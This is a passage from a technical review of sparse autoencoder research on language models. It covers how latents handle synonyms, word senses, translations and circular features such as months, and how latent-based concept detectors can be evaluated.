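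The number of latents two words share is therefore a poor guide to how close in meaning people would judge them to be. If "grief" shared more latents with "sadness" than "sorrow" did, that would not show that "grief" is closer in meaning. A measure that included the strength of each latent might have done better.

Latent sets can still reflect how words are used. Bolik and colleagues also compared 30,000 short pieces of text and found many groups with a recognisable theme, such as political conferences. One group came from pages that list the meanings of a name, as in "Carry On may refer to". These texts all contained "may refer to", but their latents overlapped most at the names. The names were different in every text, so they probably shared latents because they had the same role on the page.

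### One word with two meanings

The opposite test uses one word with several meanings. A latent that responds to the word's form should be active on "space" whether it refers to outer space or to a gap between someone's teeth, while a latent that responds to meaning should be active in only one of these cases.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built such a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the same latent was the most active one on the word in both sentences. These are the results for published SAEs:

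| Language model | Same strongest latent when the meaning is the same | Same strongest latent when the meanings differ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

In GPT-2 Small, the strongest latent depended on both the word's form and its meaning. In the other two models, it was nearly as likely to stay the same when the meaning changed as when it did not, so it is almost no evidence of the meaning. If two uses of "space" have the same strongest latent, it would often be wrong to conclude that the model treats them as one concept.

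Some latents distinguish between meanings of the same word. In one of the SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, the strongest latent on "space" in a sentence about astronauts raised the scores of "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In a sentence about teeth, a different latent raised the scores of "occupied" and "vacated". The share of pairs classified correctly rose from 60% in an SAE with about 6,000 latents to 67% in one with about 49,000, then fell slightly in one with twice as many. Guessing would give 50%.

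From about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward, the strongest latent was more likely than in earlier layers to change when the meaning did. This resembles the results for emotion vectors and negated emotion words in Claude.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. The strongest latent on a word might respond to the word's spelling or part of speech rather than its meaning, while weaker latents distinguish the two senses. The low scores for Pythia and Gemma therefore don't show that those models, or even their SAEs, fail to distinguish the senses.

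The way an SAE is trained can also cause one latent to cover two meanings. *MetaSAEs* (2026) gives examples from SAEs trained with an added penalty on latents that can be broken down into simpler ones. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too", while the penalized SAE had a separate latent for each. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had a latent for "cookies" that covered both the food and the files that websites store, while the penalized SAE used one latent for the food and two for the files. These are selected cases, but in each one the model's activations must already have contained the distinction for an SAE to recover it.

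### From changed latents to changed concepts

An SAE's encoder always gives the same output for the same activation, so if "sadness" and "feeling sad" activate different latents, the model's activations for them must differ. The difference may be tiny, because a small change can turn off a latent that is just above its threshold. It may also concern grammar, position or the preceding word instead of the emotion.

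To compare two expressions fairly, researchers need to know how much the active latents change when the concept stays the same. They could measure what share of the latents is lost between "sadness" and "deep sadness", or between "her sadness" and "the sadness". If adding "deep" already removes half of the latents active on "sadness", losing half between "sadness" and "sad" is no evidence that the model has two concepts. Even a moderate loss lowers the Jaccard index a lot. If two expressions each have 60 active latents and share 30, their index is only 0.33.

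Pairs such as "darkness" and "dark" or "kindness" and "kind" would help to identify how much of the difference between "sadness" and "sad" is grammatical. Latents that change in the same way in all of these pairs probably respond to whether the word is a noun or an adjective. Latents that distinguish "sadness" from "sad" but do not change in the same way in the other pairs are better candidates for a difference in meaning, though they could still be responding to a single word.

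Researchers could then run the intervention test described earlier on only these candidates. If the latents led the model to predict different behaviour, such as crying after one expression and withdrawal after the other, researchers could reasonably conclude that the model represents two kinds of sadness.

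## Paraphrases, translations and alternative names

"Sadness" and "sad" are similar in spelling and meaning, so a latent that is active on both could be responding to either similarity. A translation separates the two, because the German "Traurigkeit" means much the same as "sadness" but is spelled very differently. Paraphrases and alternative names allow a similar test within one language.

### Matching names by their latents

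NELL and DBpedia are large databases that sort things into classes. To combine them, someone has to work out that NELL's class "trainstation" is the same as DBpedia's "RailwayStation". In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to find such pairs.

Their method, SAE-IDF, dates from October 2026 and needs no known pairs to learn from. A language model reads each name after some context from its own database, such as an example of the class. The SAE encodes the activations at the name's tokens, and the method averages each latent's activation over those tokens and over all the contexts. It then gives rare latents more weight. If $a_j(s)$ is the average activation of latent $j$ on name $s$, its weighted value is

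$$w_j(s) = a_j(s)\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_j}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of names in a reference collection and $n_j$ is the number of those names on which latent $j$ is active. With 1,000 names, a latent active on 999 of them gets a weight of 0, one active on 99 gets 2.3, and one active on 9 gets 4.6. Text search has long used the same weighting, called inverse document frequency, because a rare word reveals more about a document's topic than "the" does.

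The method scores two names $s$ and $t$ by the cosine similarity of their weighted lists. This score is a sum with one term per latent,

$$c_j = \frac{w_j(s)\,w_j(t)}{\lVert w(s)\rVert\,\lVert w(t)\rVert}$$

so researchers can see how much each latent contributes to a match. In an SAE with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, two latents about railroads and stations supplied 93% of the match between "trainstation" and "RailwayStation". When Yang and colleagues compared the model's ordinary activations instead, "RailwayStation" came only fifth, and a class for car engines came first.

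The example is good evidence that different names can share a latent, but it is an easy case. Both names contain "station", and simple text comparison already did well on these two databases. Yang and colleagues scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. Text comparison scored 0.936, ordinary activations 0.931 and SAE-IDF 0.976.

### Terms in other languages

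Translation is a harder test. Yang and colleagues used a collection of terms for organising academic conferences, in which each Chinese, Russian or Arabic term has an English counterpart in a different conference vocabulary. These are the scores with Gemma 2 9B:

| Language | Text comparison | Ordinary activations | Activations without their main common direction | Unweighted latents | Weighted latents (SAE-IDF) |
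|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Russian | 0.234 | 0.644 | 0.751 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Arabic | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.702 | 0.225 | 0.722 |

Without the weighting, the latents did much worse than the activations they came from. Across 18 comparisons, which also covered computer programs, mathematics and medical terms, unweighted latents did worse than ordinary activations in 15 and were at most 0.012 better in the other three.

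Weighting the latents helped match the Chinese word for "fee" to its English counterpart, "fee for conference". Ordinary activations ranked the English term 13th, and unweighted latents ranked it 40th. More than half of the unweighted match came from a latent labelled "mathematical or programming notation", which every candidate shares because it is active on 99% of all tokens. With the weighting, a latent for fees and payments supplied 88% of the match, and the right term ranked first.

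Latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text accounted for 56% to 91% of the unweighted similarity, depending on the task, but at most 6% of the weighted similarity. The same weighting would reduce the influence of such latents on a comparison of "sadness" and "feeling sad".

The learned latents matter too, since a random dictionary with the same weighting scored only 0.425 to 0.542 on the three languages. But the table also shows that removing the main direction shared by all the terms' activations worked almost as well as SAE-IDF, and the differences between these two methods are small enough to be noise. Much of the improvement in matching translations therefore seems to come from ignoring what all terms share. The main advantage of latents here is that they show what a match consists of.

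For these translated terms, about a quarter of the weighted similarity came from latents that were active in both languages even though their labels mention a particular word or script. A latent labelled with one English word may therefore also cover its translations, which is another reason to distrust labels. Yang and colleagues analysed only correct matches, so their figures probably overstate how often translations share a latent.

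A shared latent can also hide a difference. The Chinese term for "has first name" matched "has name" more closely than it matched "has first name", because a latent labelled "variable names in programming code" dominated both matches. Comparing ordinary activations gave the correct match. Similarly, one strong latent for sadness could make "sad", "gloomy" and "heartbroken" seem more alike than they are in the model.

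On translation, the score of the unweighted latents fell from 0.42 to 0.14 as the dictionary grew to a million latents, while SAE-IDF peaked at 0.774 with about 65,000 latents and fell to 0.730 with a million. Larger dictionaries might split a concept into separate latents for each language, which would lower the scores. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the SAEs they compared also differed in L0. On one of the mathematical tasks, however, SAE-IDF improved with every doubling of the dictionary.

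### Merging several systems

Combining more than two systems requires matches that agree with each other. Yang and colleagues tested this on 489 mathematical problems that people had written out for four proof assistants, which are proof-checking programs with very different notations. They linked two statements if each was the other's best match, then merged all statements connected by links.

| Method | Links that were correct | Statements linked | Groups after merging (correct number: 489) |
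|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 90% | 34% | 1,096 |
| Unweighted latents | 62% | 30% | 1,143 |
| SAE-IDF | 98% | 64% | 758 |

SAE-IDF's links were also consistent. In 98% of cases, following them from one proof assistant to a second and then to a third led to the same statement as going directly from the first to the third. Its remaining errors were mostly missing links, which left versions of the same problem in separate groups.

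Merging works here because two versions either state the same problem or don't. Near-synonyms are only similar, and small differences can add up along a chain. "Sad" might match "gloomy", "gloomy" might match "listless", and "listless" might match "tired", which would put "sad" and "tired" in one group. Researchers who want to group near-synonyms by shared latents should compare every pair in a group directly.

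### Grammar and opposites across languages

Latents for grammar can also be shared across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. For each language, they trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as plural number or past tense, then estimated which latents in the middle layer affected each probe most.

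The top 32 latents for a property overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Another was active on plural nouns in English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every influential latent shared by at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 67%, so a small number of very general latents carried most of the information. These figures measure the effect on probes, but the researchers also used such latents to change the grammar of the model's translations.

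A latent that is active on both "sadness" and "Traurigkeit" might not represent the emotion, because both words are also singular nouns. Comparing "sadness" with "sich traurig fühlen" ("to feel sad") would be a better test, because the two differ in language and grammar. A latent that is active on these two but not on the matching expressions for anger would be a good candidate for representing sadness itself.

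Some of the best evidence about word meanings comes from Anthropic. In 2025, its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a relative of the SAE that learns sparse components for the computations in a model's layers. The same core components for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Together they activated a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. Of the 27 components the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

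The researchers then replaced the components for "small" with components for "hot" from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they replaced the components for opposites with English ones for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language, although this took about six times the components' normal strength. The shared components therefore affect the model's answers, which their activity across languages would not prove on its own.

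Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. The shared components still had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages. The proportion of components shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If the same is true of near-synonyms, experiments on small models such as GPT-2 will underestimate the amount of sharing in larger models.

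Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether the sharing exists only because English dominates the training text. They trained models on different mixtures of languages. Models trained without any English had the same shared structure, and language-specific processing again appeared in the later layers.

### Latents that miss similar texts

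These studies show that a latent can be active on very different wordings, but not how often it fails to activate on one. The texts that activate a latent can't show this, because they exclude those on which it should have been active but wasn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) therefore measures each latent's sensitivity, the share of new texts similar to its activating texts on which it is also active.

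For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. For a latent for watermelons, for example, it would write new passages about watermelons. They didn't include a label for the latent in the prompt, since doing so in early tests had produced texts that were less likely to activate the latent, apparently because labels are sometimes too general.

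Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a published SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. They kept a latent only if at least 15 passages in two million tokens activated it and at least 90% of those passages still did when shortened. This left 2,061 latents, so the results describe fairly common latents that don't need much context.

Most of them scored well. But among the 1,347 whose labels predicted their activations very accurately, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Chance does not explain these low scores, even with only ten texts per latent. If every latent were truly active on 87% of similar texts and the ten texts were independent, only about 0.5% of latents would score 0.5 or less, compared with the 6% that did.

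Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, human judges compared new texts with a latent's known examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples. The latents were therefore failing to activate on texts that people considered to be of the same kind.

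Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how common the latents were, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. The true decline may be steeper, because the filter excluded 79% of latents in the largest SAEs and only 51% in those with 65,000.

A single latent can also miss many paraphrased examples of a concept. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) identified latents for five personality traits using 500 pairs of contrasting texts per trait, then had another language model paraphrase every text. The same latents still met the selection criteria, so they did not depend entirely on the original wording. But the latent for openness was active on only 208 of the 500 paraphrased texts showing that trait, and the best latent, for extraversion, missed 54. These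 figures don't show how many of the misses were caused by the paraphrasing.

### Narrow misses in TopK SAEs

In a TopK SAE, only the latents with the $k$ highest scores are active. Suppose a sadness latent scores 1.00 on one sentence, where the cutoff is 0.95. A paraphrase lowers the latent's score to 0.97 but raises several others, which moves the cutoff to 0.99. The latent becomes inactive although its score has barely changed. Bolik and colleagues noted the same problem when adjectives are added to nouns, since the fixed limit means any new latent has to displace an old one.

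In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a short web text was also active on a paraphrase of it, mainly in GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that the meaning had stayed the same. They focused on latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which they call rare.

In one example, "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" became "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". One latent ranked 128th for the first sentence, the last rank the SAE keeps, and 155th for the second. This shows a change in rank but not necessarily in whether the latent was active, because TopK SAEs also set negative scores to zero, so some latents near the bottom of the top 128 are inactive.

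Huang and colleagues varied the dictionary size and $k$ separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 64 and then 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.591 and then 0.497, while increasing the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 latents made almost no difference. Larger values of $k$ also improved reconstruction, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would have favored those with the least sensitive rare latents.

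With a larger $k$, the scores around the cutoff are closer together. The share of texts with a near-tie for the last active place rose from 10% to 54%. In the SAE with the largest dictionary and $k$, the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rises slightly with the number of active latents. The type of SAE can't fully explain the difference, because Tian and colleagues also used some TopK SAEs. They generated new texts with similar content and averaged over all the latents that passed their filter, while Huang and colleagues used close paraphrases and looked at one frequency range. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, even though it was trained on single tokens. This averaging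 weakens a latent that is strongly active on one word, which may push it towards the cutoff. Their results may therefore exaggerate how often a latent for a word such as "sadness" drops out.

As a repair, they trained SAEs on pairs of texts and paraphrases with an extra penalty. For each latent $i$ that is active on the original, the penalty is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma-(z_i(x')-B(x'))\big)$$

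where $z_i(x')$ is the latent's score on the paraphrase, $B(x')$ summarises the eight scores just below the cutoff, and $\gamma$ is a small safety margin. The penalty is zero once the latent is far enough above its nearest competitors.

On texts not used to design the penalty, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A simpler penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff on every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. The first penalty helped less in other language models. It raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 in a Qwen model and made little difference in Gemma 2 9B.

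Part of the improvement may only reflect latents staying active more often regardless of the text. After the repair, the share of active latents that stayed active on true paraphrases rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the difference between this share and the share for unrelated paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so the latents also became more likely to stay active on texts with a different meaning. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the repair makes latents easier to interpret.

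### How meaning can survive when latents drop out

Yang and colleagues needed two names to share a few rare latents, whereas the sensitivity tests required one particular latent to be active every time. Suppose a concept has five latents and every wording activates three of them. Any two wordings then share at least one latent, because three and three add up to more than five. But if the five are used equally often, each is active on only 60% of wordings. Matching by latents would work well even though no single latent was reliably active. Averaging over several contexts, as SAE-IDF does, increases the overlap further.

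A latent that drops out also doesn't mean that the model has lost the concept. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for stable meaning in the activations themselves, without an SAE. They compared the changes caused by paraphrasing a text with those caused by changing its meaning, and searched for directions $v$ with a high ratio

$$\frac{v^{\top} S_{\text{meaning}}\,v}{v^{\top} S_{\text{paraphrase}}\,v}$$

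The two matrices $S$ describe how much the activations vary in each direction, so the ratio is high in directions where meaning has a much larger effect than wording. Changes in meaning moved the activations mostly in directions that paraphrasing did not. This separation was clearest at certain depths in the model, and interventions suggested that the directions that stay stable under paraphrasing affect the model's output.

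An SAE encodes both kinds of change at once. A paraphrase that barely changes the stable directions can still shift the activation enough to push a latent below its threshold or make another latent exceed it. Feature absorption can also keep the latent from firing when the new wording contains a word with its own latent. The model would then represent the concept in every wording, but any one latent would fire for only some of them.

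A sadness latent's miss rate on "feeling sad" needs to be compared with its miss rate on "sadness". A latent that is active on 85% of new sentences containing "sadness" would be expected to miss about 15% of those containing "feeling sad" even if it responded to both phrases equally often.

### Building a detector for a concept

People may also want to use latents to detect a concept, such as harmful requests or signs of distress. A single latent can miss cases and also be active on the wrong texts. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, the openness latent was active on 208 texts that showed the trait and 113 contrasting texts. The conscientiousness latent did much better, with 349 and 20, but it still missed three in ten of the texts that showed the trait.

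A group of latents can cover more wordings than a single latent. If three sadness latents are each active on 70% of sad messages and their misses are independent, at least one will be active on about 97%. Actual coverage may be higher if one latent is inactive because a more specific one has absorbed its content, since a group that includes both will cover those messages. It may be lower if the model does not represent an unusual message as sad, because all three latents may then miss it.

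Groups also produce more false alarms. If each of the three latents is active on 2% of other messages, the group could be active on up to 6% of them. Among 10,000 messages of which 100 are sad, the group would find about 97 of the sad ones but could raise up to 594 false alarms, while a single latent would find 70 and raise 198. Combining the latents' activation strengths in a small classifier is therefore usually better than raising an alarm whenever any of them is active. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations is a useful comparison, since probes did better than single latents at detecting first letters. If a detector made of latents is no more accurate than the probe, it is worth using only if it is easier to inspect.

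The test messages should include rewordings that developers did not use to choose the latents. All versions of a message should stay on the same side of the split between selection and testing, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Otherwise, the detector may only have to recognise a familiar story. For sadness, the test set should cover the noun, the verb phrase, near-synonyms, translations if users write in other languages, and messages that convey sadness without naming it. It should also include messages that should not raise an alarm, such as "I'm not feeling sad". Developers should report misses separately for each type of wording, because a detector that finds 95% of sad messages overall could still miss most of those that never use the word "sad".

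## Month names and dictionaries built to keep related words together

The twelve month names aren't near-synonyms, but they show how related words can be neither one feature nor a set of unrelated features. A model has to distinguish March from May, yet all the names occur in the same kinds of sentence and follow a repeating order. That order would be lost if each month had its own unrelated latent, and a single latent for all twelve couldn't tell them apart. "Sad", "sadness", "grief" and "melancholy" might also be related in this way.

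### Months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several directions. They define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to each input the feature applies to. The feature is irreducible if no rotation of those numbers separates them into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they vary roughly independently. A list with one entry per dog breed is also reducible, because only one entry is active at a time. A position on a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

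The researchers grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their decoder directions, then reconstructed the models' activations from one group at a time. In both models, the reconstructions from one group placed the months on a circle in calendar order, and those from another group did the same for the days of the week. The SAEs had spread each set of names over several latents, and the circle appeared only when the researchers combined those latents.

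The researchers also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 questions right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 got 10, although it has a circle too. In the two better models, they moved a month to another month's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

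Even so, the models may not count around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as decimal arithmetic requires, not every 12. This is compatible with the results of the earlier interventions, because moving August to March's position would change the number the model adds.

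The circle probably comes from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this regularity produces a circle in simple word-embedding models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* to other symmetries, including the one behind the circle of fifths in music. Words for sadness have no such regular spacing, so there is little reason to expect them to form a circle.

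### Seventy-seven latents or eight groups

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi designed an SAE that can keep such a family together. Their method, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of directions. It keeps the groups that respond most strongly to an activation and sets the others to zero:

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{k\in T} D_k\,a_k(x)$$

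Here $T$ is the set of active groups, $D_k$ contains the directions of group $k$, and $a_k(x)$ lists how much of each direction to use. Using all the directions in an active group counts the same towards the limit as using one.

Dalili and Mahdavi selected the Mistral 7B latents and groups that were active on at least 20% of some month name's occurrences and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. A published SAE had 77 such latents, and SASA had eight such groups. In the most important group, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

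The contrast between 77 and 8 is smaller than it looks, because each of the eight groups has eight directions, for a total of 64. The published SAE also had twice as many total directions as SASA, and about 285 active latents per token compared with SASA's 80 active directions. A similar ring for GPT-2 is weaker evidence, because the researchers fitted that projection to place the months evenly around a circle.

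A more informative comparison, on GPT-2, used equal dictionary sizes and training data. It covered ten families of words, including months, colours and animals, but not emotions. A simple classifier identified the family member (March or May, for example) in 86.2% of cases using one group of six directions, and in 68.9% using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. One group can therefore both detect a family and distinguish its members.

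Dalili and Mahdavi also tested the month group's effect by removing its directions from Mistral's activations. In prompts where a month name should come next, this lowered the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing random directions had no effect. The result shows that the group matters for predicting a month name, but it doesn't show that positions within the group determine which month. When they moved activations around the ring directly, the probabilities of the month names changed.

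### How many latents a circle needs

Dalili and Mahdavi explain the many month latents with a covering number, the smallest number of directions that can reconstruct every value of a feature to a given accuracy. Suppose the feature has $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and the error may be at most $\varepsilon$. If the SAE can use only $k$ directions at once for this feature, with $k<d$, then for small enough errors it needs at least

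$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough for perfect reconstruction, provided that their activations can be negative.

A circle with a radius of 1 has $d=2$. If only one latent can be active at a time, twelve evenly spaced latents leave a maximum error of 0.26, halfway between neighbours, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 32 latents. If two can be active at once, three latents can reconstruct the whole circle exactly, even with non-negative activations. The number of latents needed grows much faster in higher dimensions. For a six-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32.

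*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two options for continuous shapes in general. An SAE can represent a shape with a small set of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover one part. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, that study found that SAEs trained on language models split these shapes across redundant latents.

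The bound counts directions but doesn't predict which dictionary an SAE will learn. The separate proof that an L1 penalty favors extra directions concerns the loss, but it doesn't apply to TopK. In synthetic data, Dalili and Mahdavi found that a TopK SAE used about 32 latents for a 16-dimensional feature when 64 could be active on each input. When only 32 could be active, it used about 647 and reconstructed the feature much worse. It used about eight latents for a four-dimensional feature under both limits.

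Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that splitting raises the amount of data an SAE needs. Producing activations is the slow part of training, and running Mistral on a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training SASA on the results. If $N$ latents divide a feature among them, then giving each at least one example with probability $1-\delta$ requires at least

$$(N-1)\ln\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

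examples. For 32 latents and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 200. But the number of examples that they prove sufficient for finding the circle's plane in Mistral, with the same accuracy and confidence, is about 600,000. The true requirement is probably far lower, but the formulas show no saving for a shape as simple as a circle. The argument is stronger for features with many dimensions.

### Whether anything lies between the months

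The covering argument depends on the feature taking a continuous range of values. If the months occupy only twelve points on the circle, twelve latents can represent them perfectly. Engels and colleagues noted that the spaces between adjacent months and days were empty in their plots, but they also found that "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday slightly towards the day before or after it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives further evidence for continuity, because distances along a curve fitted to a model's activations matched distances between its output probabilities.

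In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether language models represent weekdays continuously, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average positions of the seven days and moved activations along it at constant speed. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output, as the earlier steering study had.

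They then tested whether the gaps between days represented anything. Moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by at most about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the ring shifted it by one to two hours. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it into the gaps. In almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text mostly shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

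Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents seven distinct states arranged in a circle. They caution that they don't fully understand why some regions are less sensitive to change, and that the model's tokens for day names account for part of the pattern. They didn't test months. If months behave the same way, the need to cover a continuous ring can't explain the 77 latents. Some of those latents might respond to abbreviations, dates or the contexts where a particular month tends to appear.

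### Trees, nested dictionaries and penalties

Other designs keep a broad meaning and its variants in separate latents but control how they relate. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give each general latent its own small set of sub-latents:

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in T}\big(z_j\,d_j+r_j(x)\big)$$

The general latent $j$, or parent, contributes its direction $d_j$ with strength $z_j$. The term $r_j(x)$ is the contribution of at most one of its sub-latents, which can be active only if the parent is. In Gemma 2 2B, one parent responded to marriage in general, including the Hindi word "Shaadi", and had separate sub-latents for marriage, engagement and divorce.

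This SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one with the same number of general latents, as expected, since each parent came with 16 or 64 extra directions. It also had less absorption and shared more latents across translations. When the eight strongest latents for the English and French versions of a text were compared, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE (16 would mean no overlap). The design needed little extra computation. However, if "grief" and "melancholy" were sub-latents of sadness, they could not both be active on a passage that expressed both.

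A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has no explicit tree. Its latents have a fixed order, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m_i$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_i \lVert x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\rVert^2$$

Suppose a general sadness latent comes early and a "grief" latent comes late. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct "grief" without its own latent, so the general latent has a reason to be active on it. This should reduce absorption, and a Matryoshka SAE did have the least in the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues. But Dalili and Mahdavi got mixed results on GPT-2:

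| Type of SAE | Prediction performance kept | First-letter absorption | Word-family absorption | Accuracy of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The first column of figures shows how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. SASA did worst on this measure. It also did worst on labels, probably because one label has to cover everything a group responds to. The Matryoshka SAE reduced prediction quality only slightly, but its early latents may still be prone to feature hedging because they form a small dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that every training run will produce the same latents.

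A different approach is the one Till proposed, penalising latents for pointing in similar directions. OrtSAE, a 2025 design by Korznikov and colleagues, does this for pairs of latents. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty, which for directions of length 1 amounts to

$$\lambda\sum_{j<k}\langle d_j,d_k\rangle^2$$

In the two-word example, separate latents for "sadness" and "feeling sad" have a cosine of 0.8, so they would add a penalty of $0.64\lambda$. A shared latent and a difference latent at a right angle to it would add none. A strong enough penalty could therefore reverse the usual preference for one latent per expression. As Till warned, the penalty could also hide real features that point in similar directions.

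In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson penalises latents that a meta-SAE can easily build from a few shared parts. This would clearly include a "sadness" latent that combines parts for "emotion" and "noun". In GPT-2 Large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and improved scores on a test of their labels by 7.6%, but it raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. With a penalty about three times as strong, the reconstruction error rose by up to 20% and the latents became more correlated.

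Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use the order of the words in a text. The topic usually lasts for many tokens, while the part of speech changes from one token to the next. They reserve 20% of the latents for lasting information and train these to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens and differently to tokens from other texts. The remaining 80% help to reconstruct what the first group leaves out. On exam questions, the first group of latents grouped tokens by subject, and the second grouped them by part of speech. Classifiers also identified a question's subject more accurately with this SAE than with others. In Gemma 2 2B, it explained slightly less of the variance than an ordinary SAE (75% compared with 76%).

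A Temporal SAE seems well suited to "sadness" and "feeling sad", since one latent could remain active throughout a sad passage while others represented the grammar. But some of the lasting latents responded to formal language rather than meaning, and a text's style can persist as long as its topic. The lasting latents might therefore capture the difference in tone between "melancholy" and "sad" along with the emotion.

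### Structure from the model or from the design

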